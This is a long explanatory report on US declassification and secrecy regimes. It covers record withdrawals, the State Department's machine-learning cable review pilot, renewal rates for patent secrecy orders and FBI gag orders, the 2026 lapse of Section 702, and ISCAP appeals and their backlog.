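Reviewers working through hundreds of millions of pages released some things by mistake, and in the late 1990s officials discovered nuclear weapons information in files open to the public. Congress responded in 1998 with the Kyl-Lott amendment, which requires agencies to examine every series of files due for automatic declassification and certify that it is "highly unlikely" to contain Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. If an agency cannot certify a series, a reviewer trained by the Department of Energy must check it page by page.

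The same incentives discourage officials from signing such certificates. David found evidence of very few, so most files got the page-by-page check. The Center failed to clear the College Park backlog on time, and it blamed the amendment more than anything else.

Other agencies started second reviews of their own, some in secret. In December 2005 Matthew Aid, a historian of intelligence, complained that documents he knew had been public were gone from the shelves. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that ten separate efforts since 1995 had removed at least 25,315 records. The Archives had let the CIA and the Air Force remove records under classified agreements, which everyone involved later accepted should not have been classified.

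The auditors examined a sample of 1,353 withdrawn records and concluded that 64 percent clearly met the standards for classification, 24 percent clearly did not and 12 percent were questionable. The share that clearly met the standards ranged from 50 to 98 percent across the efforts.

In one case, the CIA re-examined 55 boxes of State Department intelligence files that had been open since 1995. After reviewing the first batch it wanted withdrawn, it proposed to classify less than one percent of the records in full and 68 percent in part, and to release the rest. It then withheld the whole batch, along with a group of about the same size that had never been classified, so that nobody could infer from the gaps what it was trying to hide. In other cases, the CIA classified 50-year-old documents only because one of its officials was listed as having received a copy.

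The audit supports both sides of the argument about automatic declassification. The security agencies were right that early reviewers had released real secrets, in many cases because they did not recognize another agency's information. But withdrawing a document that had been on open shelves for years often did little good, especially if someone had already published it, and could draw attention to the passage that worried the agency. ISOO also pointed out that the designers of the 1995 rule had accepted that some sensitive records would get out, because they thought 25 years would usually have reduced the harm and the most sensitive files would be exempt.

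The agencies also avoided the limits on reclassification. Since 2003, the order had allowed them to reclassify released information only with written approval from the agency head or deputy and a report to ISOO. No agency had reported a case. They held that their records had been released without proper authority and were therefore still classified, so withdrawing them was not reclassification. But the auditors found that the original declassification had apparently been proper for at least 12 percent of the sample.

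According to an account hosted by George Washington University, Allen Weinstein, the head of the National Archives, suspended reclassification until the audit was complete. Interim rules required the Archives to tell the public when it withdrew records and how many, so its *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* lists withdrawals by quarter and responsible agency. Secret withdrawals had continued for years because readers couldn't tell a document was missing unless they remembered it, so publishing the counts was probably the most useful reform.

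### More records than people can read

Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working mainly on declassification in fiscal 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Only 390 of them, or 28 percent, worked on automatic declassification, while 539 handled requests under the Freedom of Information Act. This division is understandable, because people who file requests may complain or sue, whereas nobody is waiting for a particular box of records from 2001.

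The records now falling due are increasingly digital. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the State Department's review program, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that his reviewers could process at most eight million pages a year, or just over one terabyte. President Clinton's library holds about four terabytes of digital records, George W. Bush's 80 and Barack Obama's 250. Much of that is unclassified or belongs to other agencies, but reviewing even a few percent of the Obama material would take the department's staff several years.

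The first problem arose with diplomatic cables, the formal messages between Washington and its embassies. Charlston's reviewers were handling over 100,000 cables a year and expected more than 650,000 a year by 2030. In *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, State Department analysts Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) write that manual review had become unsustainable and that failing to finish it by the end of the year puts national security at risk. Unread cables would be declassified on 31 December even if they contained secrets.

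### Review by machine

The department began testing a machine learning model in October 2022. Its data scientists used cables from 1995 and 1996 that people had already reviewed to train the model to sort cables into those the department could release, those it had to protect and those the model could not classify with confidence. They then compared its results with human decisions on cables from 1997. The model was correct on 99.29 percent of the cables it judged could be declassified, but on only 81.43 percent of those it judged should stay classified, because its designers had deliberately made it cautious.

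For the cables of 1998, staff first reviewed a sample by hand and retrained the model on it, since both the topics in the cables and the sensitivities of the day had changed. The model then sorted the whole year in 20 minutes:

| Result for 1998 cables | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No State Department exemption needed | 72,891 | 60% |
| Should stay classified | 1,427 | 1% |
| Undecided | 47,218 | 39% |

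If the error rate from 1997 held for 1998, about 500 of the cables marked for release contained something the department would have wanted to protect. People validate every decision to withhold and read the cables close to the threshold, but most of the cables marked for release get only quality checks. A wrongly withheld cable is therefore more likely to be caught than a wrongly released one. Whether 500 is too many depends on what those cables reveal, because exposing one informant would matter more than releasing hundreds of stale remarks about trade talks. The error rate does not measure that difference.

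"Correct" here means that the model agreed with earlier human reviewers. If those reviewers withheld too much, as is likely given the incentives described earlier, the model has learned to do the same, and copying their excess caution raises its accuracy score. The comparison has also shown where the reviewers were inconsistent with one another, which gives the department a chance to correct both the reviewers and the model. To find out whether the model's decisions are right, and not just consistent with the reviewers', the department would need a panel to judge a sample of cables without seeing the model's answer or the original reviewer's.

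Eric Stein, a senior State Department official, told a conference that the model was 97 percent as accurate as people and that some of the remaining errors came from faulty data, Federal News Network reported. The outlet put the cost at about $400,000, far less than the salaries of a review staff. The US State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume left for people by 80 percent. Charlston's figure a year earlier was a 60 percent cut in labor. The department was by then also trying the model on another type of file in a second pilot, which it launched after the success of the first, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024).

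Other agencies have since followed, but there is less published evidence about their tools. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a July 2025 visit at which the CIA demonstrated several tools for speeding up declassification. It also mentions that the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, which is affiliated with a university, was testing models on real data. The report gives no error rates for the CIA's tools or the laboratory's models, so readers cannot compare them with the State Department's model's performance on the 1997 cables.

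Cables are also about the easiest material for a model. They have a uniform format, they were digital from the start, and years of past decisions were available for training. Emails and their attachments are far less uniform. The model handled information from other agencies poorly, so it saves the least effort on the documents that already wait longest for referral. Much of the government's information is still on paper, as ISOO told the president in August 2025, and someone has to scan it before a model can read it.

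## Secrecy that lapses unless it is renewed

Under an expiry clause, or sunset, a secrecy order ends on a set date unless it is renewed. If the order lasts one year, the agency has to decide every year whether to keep it, whereas it can ignore a 25-year deadline for most of the 25 years. Whoever wants the information kept secret has to act and, in most versions, give a reason. This reverses the usual default, under which secrecy continues until someone acts to end it.

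The weak point is the official who decides on renewal, because she faces the same imbalance of blame as the official who imposed the secrecy. If renewing takes only a signature, she will probably sign. Figures from three American regimes give some idea of how often that happens.

### Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid inventors to disclose inventions they have applied to patent. The decision belongs to the head of an interested agency, such as the Air Force. If that official thinks publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, as the patent office explains in the Federal Register (2025).

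A patent secrecy order lasts up to one year, and the patent office can renew it for a year at a time, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*. The Invention Secrecy Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. For a renewal, the agency that asked for the order has to tell the patent office that the national interest still requires it, and the commissioner must then renew it.

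Suppose an engineer with no government contract applies for a patent on a coating that hides objects from radar, and the Air Force obtains a secrecy order on 1 March 2026. If the Air Force does not ask to renew it by 1 March 2027, she is free to talk about her coating. If it asks for another year, she can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the patent office. But she would have to persuade the secretary to overrule the Air Force on a question of national security, and she may not know which feature of the coating concerns the Air Force.

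The Act also lets her claim compensation from the agency for the damage the order causes, and sue if they cannot agree on a sum. She will struggle to prove her loss, though, because she could not show the coating to anyone and so has never had an offer for it.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes the patent office's counts of these orders. The table combines the counts in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* with those for earlier years in FAS (2015), FAS (2016) and a later FAS post on 2017. It adds the share of existing orders that the government lifted.

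| Fiscal year | In force at start | New | Rescinded | Share rescinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,520 | 95 | 36 | 0.7% |
| 2016 | 5,579 | 121 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 2017 | 5,680 | 132 | 28 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 5,915 | 61 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 5,976 | 87 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 6,057 | 125 | 27 | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 6,155 | 356 | 40 | 0.6% |

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 orders were in force. The only later figure is 6,543, from a speaker in the video *Your patent sucks*.

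In each of the seven years, the number of orders in force at the start, plus new orders, minus rescinded ones, exactly equals the number at the end. So no order lapsed because an agency failed to renew it, unless the patent office records lapsed orders as rescinded. Over the seven years, agencies renewed orders about 40,700 times and ended 157 orders. At that rate, the government would take more than two centuries to lift as many orders as are now in force.

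These numbers are less damning than they look, because most orders cover inventions the government helped to develop. If the Navy pays for a classified sonar, the order on the patent application mostly just matches the project's classification, and renewing the order every year may be correct. The Navy accounted for 168 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and the Air Force for 113.

The stronger case against routine renewal concerns "John Doe" orders, which agencies impose on private inventors who had no government support. Agencies issued 39 new ones in 2017, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. The published figures don't show how many of these the government later lifted, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats private inventors any differently from government contractors. FAS (2013) suggested that John Doe orders might be open to challenge as prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which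 American courts rarely accept. At the time, no inventor seemed to have brought such a case.

The workload is also large. Agencies had 6,155 orders to reconsider in fiscal 2024, or about 25 every working day. An official who understood the technology could perhaps judge only a few of those a day properly.

### Gags on national security letters

A national security letter is an FBI demand to a phone company, internet provider, bank or credit bureau for a customer's records, made without a judge's approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites an estimate that 97 percent of these letters carry a gag, which forbids the company to reveal that the letter exists. To impose the gag, an FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations.

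Until 2015 the FBI had no duty to review the gag orders it issued with national security letters. President Obama had said in 2014 that this secrecy should end within a fixed time unless the government showed a real need for more, and Congress then required the FBI to review gags "at appropriate intervals". The FBI's *Termination Procedures for National Security Letter Nondisclosure Requirement* (2017) sets out the resulting rules, which took effect in early 2016. A gag ends three years after the FBI opens a full investigation, or when the investigation closes, unless the FBI finds that one of the original grounds still applies. If a gag continues after the three-year review, the FBI must review it again when the investigation closes.

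The case agent has to justify each decision in writing. A supervisor, a lawyer and a more senior supervisor then approve it before a special agent in charge, or an equivalent official at headquarters, makes the final decision. The original gag went through the same steps, and the agent may reuse the original reasons if the current facts still support them. Headquarters reviews the decision once more, for consistency between field offices, only if the officials decide to lift the gag. Ending secrecy therefore takes more work than continuing it, whereas an expiry clause is meant to make continuing it harder.

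The default is also weaker in practice than on paper. If the FBI misses a review, the gag should end, but the company doesn't know when the investigation opened or closed, so it can't tell that the review date has passed. It finds out that the gag has ended when the FBI writes to say so. The procedures state that they create no right anyone can enforce against the government.

EFF sued for figures on the outcomes of the reviews. In a letter settling part of the case, Justice Department lawyer Heiman (2019) reported 11,874 reviews up to 7 September 2017. The FBI lifted the gag in 760 of them, or 6.4 percent, and kept it in the other 11,114.

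EFF concludes that the procedures fail to end what are in effect permanent gags. The 6.4 percent doesn't prove this by itself, because the figures mix reviews of closed cases with reviews of cases still open after three years, and an open terrorism investigation is a good reason to stay quiet. The gaps in the rules are better evidence. A gag that survives the review at the end of a case never comes up for review again. If the case closed before the procedures took effect, the gag never comes up at all, which is why the phone company CREDO Mobile was still under a gag from 2011 when EFF wrote. (EFF represents CREDO in court, but the text of the procedures supports its reading here.)

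The FBI was also falling behind. It reviewed about 594 gags a month but issued more than 850 letters a month even in 2018, a slow year. EFF estimated that reviews and court cases together had ended about 800 gags, out of some 500,000 letters issued since 2001.

A company that doesn't want to wait can object, and the FBI, which imposed the gag, then has to justify it to a judge. The ACLU's *National Security Letter Gag Order FOIA* explains that this arrangement, known as reciprocal notice, is meant to make judges consider for themselves whether secrecy is necessary. But the company has to start the process, and may have to repeat it if the judge upholds the gag, for the sake of a customer who doesn't know this is happening. Most companies don't seem to care much about speaking, since EFF found that most of those the FBI had released from gags published nothing.

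In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a challenge to the letters statute by CREDO and another company, Cloudflare. It accepted that gags with no time limit raised a constitutional problem but found that the review procedures "largely address this concern". The judges had to rely on the procedures as written, because the government did not release the figures until two years later.

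### Software flaws the government keeps

When US agencies discover a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, they can report it so that the maker fixes it, or keep it secret and use it to break into an adversary's computers. They decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to argue for it before a review board that includes other agencies, some of whose job is to defend networks. Private researchers usually give the maker a fixed time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

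The government published the charter for the process in November 2017. It requires the board to revisit any decision to withhold a flaw after one year, The Washington Times (2017) reported. This duty to reassess is weaker than an expiry clause, because the software's maker doesn't automatically get the details if the board misses the date. The board weighs the flaw's value to spies against the danger to everyone who uses the software. That balance can shift quickly. Flaws in Microsoft software that the National Security Agency had kept to itself leaked and became part of WannaCry, a 2017 attack that disabled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

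No outsider can object to a decision to withhold a flaw, because the software's maker doesn't know it exists. Only the officials on the board can argue for disclosure. Unlike the FBI's approval chain, the board includes people with a professional interest in disclosing.

Dark Reading reported in 2017 that the charter promised yearly statistics on how many flaws the government kept and how many it disclosed. The first public figures, for fiscal 2023, give only the number disclosed. The government disclosed 39 flaws that year, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 had come before the board for the first time and ten were reconsidered cases from earlier years. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 the makers had since fixed.

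The ten flaws disclosed after reconsideration made up a quarter of the year's disclosures, and they are the best evidence in any of these regimes that periodic review can reverse a decision. Their significance depends on how many old decisions the board reconsidered. If it reconsidered 20, it changed its mind half the time, and if it reconsidered 2,000, it lifted secrecy about as often as the agencies that renew patent orders. Congress receives a classified report with the number of flaws submitted for review. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the report also counts flaws that agencies excluded from the process altogether.

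### Section 702 and the expiry of a whole law

Congress also puts expiry dates on security laws, and in 2026 it let the expiry date pass for an important one, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 allowed intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages that Americans sent to those foreigners, and the FBI could search for these without a warrant. Section 702 was a surveillance power rather than a secrecy order, but deciding whether to renew it raised the same difficulty, although here hundreds of elected politicians had to decide in public.

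Supporters of expiry dates can point to the 2024 renewal, which included more than 50 reforms according to a fact sheet from House Intelligence Committee Democrats. FBI searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The law doesn't explain the whole drop, since it wrote into statute approval procedures that the FBI already had, and the FBI may have tightened those partly because it knew a vote was coming. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) objected that the FBI did not track all its searches, so the real number could be much higher. A deadline also gives people who want a broader power a chance to bargain, and Goitein pointed out that the same renewal greatly widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help.

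The 2024 law set another expiry date in April 2026, and what followed was a long series of votes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened in Congress |
|---|---|
| Mid-April | Five-year and 18-month renewals fail in the House; both chambers extend the law to 30 April |
| 29 April | House passes a three-year renewal, 235–191 |
| 30 April | Congress extends the law by 45 days; the House vote is 261–111 |
| 5 June | Senate refuses to take up the three-year bill, 47–52 |
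| 11 June | House rejects another temporary extension, 198–218 |
| 12 June | Section 702 expires |

This was the first lapse since Congress created the power in 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted. It does not prove that expiry clauses work. Many members wanted a warrant requirement, and their opposition sank the longer renewals in April, but the final extension failed largely because of a dispute over an appointment. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that Democrats refused to vote for an extension until he withdrew the choice. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the parties had been "on the cusp" of a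 deal before that, according to Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026), in *FISA*.

The vote on the three-year bill was also hard to interpret as a judgment on surveillance. The bill would have tightened the rules for FBI searches, but Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* notes that it would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. A senator who voted against taking it up might have objected to either part.

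The lapse did not stop the collection. A special court approves the program's procedures each year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that approvals already in force continue until they expire. The court issued the latest approval in March 2026, so agencies could continue collecting until 17 March 2027. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the communications collected. This is to be expected while the approval lasts, so it is not evidence of how much the power matters.

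Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, accepted in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that the lapse was not "a horrific risk", but thought it irresponsible to run any risk that Congress could have avoided. For example, companies might refuse to cooperate even if the court would soon order them to. He doesn't weigh an advantage of the delayed effect, which gave Congress nine months to debate the law. If surveillance had stopped at midnight on 12 June, the pressure to renew the law unchanged would have been enormous.

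Congress may not use them. In November 2026 supporters wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before the newly elected members took office. Himes argued for acting quickly because a renewal in the next Congress would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would deny members a proper debate. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In early December negotiators were still working on the defense bill.

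The public could not fully judge the program because the court's March 2026 order was classified. Two leading senators asked the government to publish the order within 15 days, but it was still secret in December.

### What makes a renewal a real decision

Officials may keep renewing secrecy because the danger has lasted, so a high renewal rate does not prove that they renew out of habit. A better test is whether they lift old orders more often than new ones, and gags in closed cases more often than gags in open ones, as they should if they are judging each secret individually. None of the published figures for patents or gags allows this check, though the agencies must hold the dates needed for it.

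Whether a secret is renewed seems to depend most on who decides. In the patent and FBI regimes, the people who wanted the secret also decide whether to keep it, and they do so well over 90 percent of the time. Congress, which did not run the surveillance program, refused several renewals in a few months. The software board falls somewhere in between, and it reversed at least ten earlier decisions in a year. The comparison is rough, because a law, a gag and a software flaw are very different things, but the pattern fits the incentives. An outside body can also have bad reasons for its decision, as the quarrel over Pulte showed, so it should vote on each renewal separately, not as part of a larger bill.

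Written reasons help less if officials can copy old ones. The FBI requires a written justification for every gag it keeps, but lets the agent rely on the previous one. It would be better if the agent had to state what has happened since the last decision and why the danger remains. It would also be better to require the extra headquarters review when the FBI keeps a gag, instead of when it lifts one.

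Publishing renewal rates takes little effort and lets outsiders see that something may be wrong, but it doesn't fix the problem. FAS has published the patent figures for years without any visible effect on how many orders the government lifts. Rates are most useful to people who can act on them. For example, the Ninth Circuit might have looked harder at the FBI's procedures if it had known that 94 percent of reviews left the gag in place.

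A cap on renewals is the only one of these features that works even if every official renews by habit. Brazil allows its most secret information one renewal, but the American rules on patents and letters have no such limit. A cap would suit a gag on a phone company, because an investigation that closed ten years ago rarely still needs protection. It would be reckless for a weapon design that is still as dangerous as when it was new. For secrets of that kind, a rule could instead make each renewal harder to get than the last, so that the agency can extend an order once by itself but then needs an outside body's consent. The agency could keep a secret for as long as it was dangerous, provided it kept persuading people who had no part in creating it.

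## Requesting review and appealing a refusal

Mandatory declassification review (MDR) lets an outsider challenge a secret without waiting for a deadline or a renewal date. Anyone who can identify a classified document can require the responsible agency to review it, however recent it is, and to declassify whatever no longer needs protection. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to ISCAP, the interagency panel that can overrule the agency and also rules on exemptions from automatic declassification.

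### What a request must contain

Executive Order 13526 sets three conditions for a request. The request must describe the document precisely enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. The document must not be in one of the operational files, mostly at intelligence agencies, that Congress has exempted from search. The information must not be the subject of a pending lawsuit. The order also excludes the sitting president's own papers. If an agency has reviewed the same information within the past two years, it can send the requester its earlier answer.

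The first condition rules out most casual inquiries. An agency can reject a request for "everything on Indonesia in 1963", but it has to look for "the embassy's telegram of 18 September 1963 on the riots in Jakarta". Historians learn of such documents from footnotes, from archive catalogues, and from the slips that archivists leave in a folder when they remove a classified page. Someone without any of these clues can't use MDR.

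A researcher who found a reference to the embassy memo of June 1990, for example, could request it and should at least get the paragraph on staffing.

### MDR or a freedom of information request

The researcher could instead file under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that gives the public a right to agency records. If she files both kinds of request for the same information, the agency will make her choose one.

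| | MDR | FOIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Statute |
| Records covered | Classified documents that the requester can identify | Agency records of any kind, classified or not |
| Time for a first answer | One year | 20 working days, which agencies often miss |
| Appeals | To the agency, then to ISCAP | To the agency, then a lawsuit |
| Who decides last | ISCAP, unless the president overrules it | A federal court |

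FOIA has shorter deadlines and gives requesters a right they can enforce in court, so it is the obvious choice for a journalist or anyone with a lawyer. MDR is cheaper to pursue to the end, since an appeal to ISCAP needs no lawyer. It also covers some papers that FOIA doesn't, including most White House files of presidents before Reagan, which count as donated papers rather than agency records. This is why the Kennedy and Johnson libraries appear so often in ISCAP's cases.

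A requester who uses mandatory declassification review (MDR) gives up the option of going to court, because the order creates no right that a judge can enforce. If her appeal sits unread for ten years, she can complain only to the officials who were supposed to read it.

### Deadlines for the agency and for the requester

A requester can appeal to ISCAP if the agency issues a final refusal, takes more than 180 days to answer an internal appeal, or gives no initial decision within a year of receiving the request (ISOO, 2026).

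Suppose she asks for the embassy memo on 1 March 2026. If she has heard nothing by 1 March 2027, she can appeal directly to ISCAP. If the department refuses on 1 September 2026 and she appeals to it on 1 October, it has until 30 March 2027 to reply. If it doesn't, she has 60 days, until 29 May, to take the case to ISCAP.

Requesters can easily miss that 60-day window. In one case a requester appealed to the FBI on 24 August 2021. The FBI did not answer within 180 days, so he could have appealed to ISCAP between 20 February and 21 April 2022. He wrote to ISCAP in December 2023, still without an answer from the FBI. ISCAP rejected the appeal as too late, and he lost the right to outside review. The FBI faced no penalty for its own delay, though ISCAP noted that it still had to process the appeal, which it had by then held for more than two years.

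Agencies rarely answer an MDR request within a year, according to an analysis on the legal research site LLRX. Most requesters can therefore skip the internal appeal, and ISCAP, which the order set up to hear appeals, receives many cases that nobody has yet decided.

### Replies that neither confirm nor deny

Under the order, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the fact of its existence is classified. This refusal is called a Glomar reply, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist later asked for records of the agency's attempts to keep the story out of the press, and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

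The reasoning is sound in some cases. If someone asks for the CIA's file on a foreign businessman who was once an informant, the agency would expose him by admitting that it has the file, even if it withheld the contents. A Glomar reply, which neither confirms nor denies that the file exists, protects him only if the agency also gives the same reply about businessmen who were never informants. Otherwise people would learn to take the reply as confirmation that someone was an informant.

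A Glomar reply, which neither confirms nor denies that a document exists, is very hard to contest. A requester who receives an ordinary refusal learns that the document exists, and often how long it is and which ground the agency relies on. After a Glomar reply, she has to argue about whether the document's existence could be sensitive without knowing whether it exists. Her best argument is usually that officials have already acknowledged the subject in public.

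ISOO reports that in 2026 ISCAP affirmed two of the CIA's Glomar replies, which neither confirm nor deny that records exist. Judging by the case numbers, the appeals date from 2013 and 2019, so the requesters waited about 13 and seven years for a decision. Other agencies also use Glomar replies, as the National Archives did for a FOIA request in fiscal 2025.

### Challenges by people with clearances

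People with access to a secret are far better placed to object to its classification, since they know it exists and can read it. Under section 1.8 of the order, a cleared official or contractor who thinks a classification is wrong can challenge it formally. The agency must have an impartial official or panel consider the challenge, and must not retaliate. It has 60 days to respond or to say when it will. The challenger can take the matter to ISCAP if the agency has not responded after 120 days, or after losing an internal appeal.

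In fiscal 2024, ISCAP received one such appeal, from an employee or other authorized holder of information at the NSA. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the panel upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark more precisely which portions of the material were classified. Precise markings are useful because they let later writers copy the unclassified parts without marking them as classified.

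Agencies settle some challenges internally, so there are more challenges than appeals. Even so, the number of appeals is tiny for a government that has given millions of people security clearances. The order forbids retaliation, but a supervisor may still not welcome a challenge. Insiders also tend to challenge markings that get in the way of their work, and they have much less reason to spend time on a 1963 telegram that only a historian wants.

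### How ISCAP decides

President Clinton created ISCAP in 1995. Its members are senior representatives of the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA's director can appoint a temporary member, who votes only on information that came from the CIA.

The panel can affirm the agency's decision, reverse all or part of it, or send the case back (a remand). The bylaws, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, require a majority of the members present for any reversal, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against reversal. If six members attend and two abstain, all four of the others must vote to reverse. A three–three tie also leaves the document classified.

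If ISCAP rules against an agency, the agency's head has 60 days to petition the president through the National Security Advisor, and the information stays classified until the president decides. A requester who loses has no such appeal. ISCAP has no power over Restricted Data, the separate category for nuclear weapons information.

ISCAP is outside the agency that keeps the secret but still part of the government. Its results suggest that members mostly don't protect one another's secrets in the hope of getting the same treatment, even though four of the six permanent members represent departments or offices that classify a great deal themselves.

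### What the panel has released

According to Unredacted, ISCAP reviewed more than 2,400 documents through fiscal 2015 and released more information from over 1,800 of them, declassifying 694 in full. In roughly three-quarters of cases, officials from several agencies decided that the original agency had withheld information it should have released.

The panel decided 14 appeals in fiscal 2024, which covered 33 documents:

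| Result | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified in full | 20 | 140 |
| Declassified in part | 6 | 258 |
| Still classified in full | 7 | 38 |

The documents declassified in full averaged seven pages, while those declassified in part averaged 43. Most of the pages were therefore in documents that still have gaps, and the count doesn't show how large the gaps are. The documents declassified in full included a set from the Kennedy Library on American involvement in Laos in 1961. The government had previously withheld the entire set.

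In 1998, in one of its first notable decisions, ISCAP released in full a September 1964 memo from National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy to President Johnson about who could authorize the use of nuclear weapons in an emergency. The defense agencies had refused to release the memo's substance.

These rates do not mean that agencies are wrong three times out of four, because people appeal the refusals they think they can overturn, and the experienced researchers who file most appeals are good at picking them. Documents can also become less sensitive while an appeal is pending. If an agency refuses to release a document in 2014 and ISCAP releases it in 2024, both decisions may have been right when they were made. To distinguish mistaken refusals from outdated ones, ISCAP would have to record whether it thought each refusal was wrong when the agency made it.

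The panel also upholds secrecy when it finds a specific reason to. In 2026 it affirmed the classification of three documents in full, including a secret 1963 telegram that it kept closed to protect a human source. In March it released only parts of a document on Project Greek Island, the bunker for Congress under a West Virginia hotel, which the *Washington Post* had exposed in 1992.

### A queue of 1,200 appeals

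ISCAP received 34 new appeals in fiscal 2024. It decided 14 and closed another 44 because they did not meet the requirements or the requester withdrew them. About 1,200 were pending. The panel's backlog therefore shrank by 24, and at that pace it would take about 50 years to clear.

Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because it depends on the panel continuing to close three appeals for every one it decides. If the panel had to decide all of them at 14 a year, the existing queue would take more than 85 years, and new appeals would arrive more than twice as fast as it decided them. The docket still had over 1,200 appeals in August 2026, so the small reduction in fiscal 2024 had not lasted.

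Some waits are already long. On 31 August 2026, ISCAP released 38 documents from the files of Louis Nichols, an assistant director of the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, in a case it had numbered in 2008. The newest document dated from 1975. ISCAP was faster with two 2010 appeals over Navy documents, which it decided in late 2016, according to a post on Unredacted.

According to the LLRX analysis of the panel's 2024 log, three people had filed 820 of the 1,195 pending appeals. One of them, a retired Air Force officer and historian, had filed 424. Almost none of the pending appeals came from journalists, since few can wait ten years for a document. Appeals therefore help Cold War specialists a great deal but do little for voters who want to judge officials still in office.

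A person who expects to wait a decade has good reason to file everything now, which makes it harder to blame the three heavy users. The Unredacted post does advise researchers not to file hundreds of appeals at once or to fight over a missing sentence. LLRX also found that in some 400 cases ISCAP was waiting for an agency to send it the documents, and 290 of those cases dated from before 2018. The panel cannot decide an appeal over a document it has not seen, so an agency can keep a document secret for years just by not sending it.

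### The reforms of August 2026

On 17 August 2026 ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, signed the notice on appeals, which changes how ISCAP handles its queue. The most important change concerns cases that no agency has decided. These account for over 600 appeals, more than half of the docket, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

ISCAP can now identify these cases and vote to remand them. The agency then gets another year if it never gave an initial decision, or another 180 days if it never answered an internal appeal. Both periods allow 30 more days for ISCAP's staff to notify the agency of the vote. Remanded cases stay on ISCAP's docket, so the panel cannot make its queue look shorter by remanding them.

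One objection to remand is that it returns each case to the agency that missed the first deadline. A requester who has waited since 2017 may now have to wait another year for the same office. The notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline, and the agency still has the problems that made it miss the first, such as too few reviewers and nobody to hold them responsible for delay.

There is a reasonable case for Thomas's plan. A panel that decides 14 appeals a year cannot review 600 requests from scratch, and an agency may well release much of a 50-year-old file once someone reads it. In 2024, LLRX suggested giving agencies two years instead of one before a requester could go to ISCAP, because one year was too short and sent the panel too many appeals. Remand gives agencies about the same amount of time. But LLRX also wanted penalties for agencies that fail to send their records,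 and the notice has none.

The order already has a better incentive in its rule for referrals, which declassifies an agency's information if the agency does not respond within a year. A similar rule for remanded appeals would give agencies a reason to respond. It would sometimes release a document that should have stayed classified, so a cautious version could apply only to records over 50 years old and exclude information about human sources.

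The notice also sets deadlines meant to keep agencies from sending their documents late. ISCAP's staff must tell the agency about a new appeal within 30 days, and the agency then has 60 days to hand over what the panel needs. If it can't, it must explain why and say when it will.

### Making one decision count for many

ISCAP could have more effect through the precedents it sets than through the documents it reviews. Agencies make so many classification decisions that 14 rulings a year matter only if other officials apply them. That was the original hope, and Roslyn Mazer, who chaired the panel, said in 1999 that its decisions could "affect the declassification of many thousands of documents" beyond those it reviewed.

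The order requires only that agencies "consider" the panel's decisions when they declassify, and Unredacted found it hard to tell whether the CIA and the Defense Department had changed anything as a result. LLRX compared the panel to an appeals court whose rulings the lower courts ignore. The panel also published no real opinions explaining its decisions, so officials who wanted to follow them had to guess which feature of a document had decided the case.

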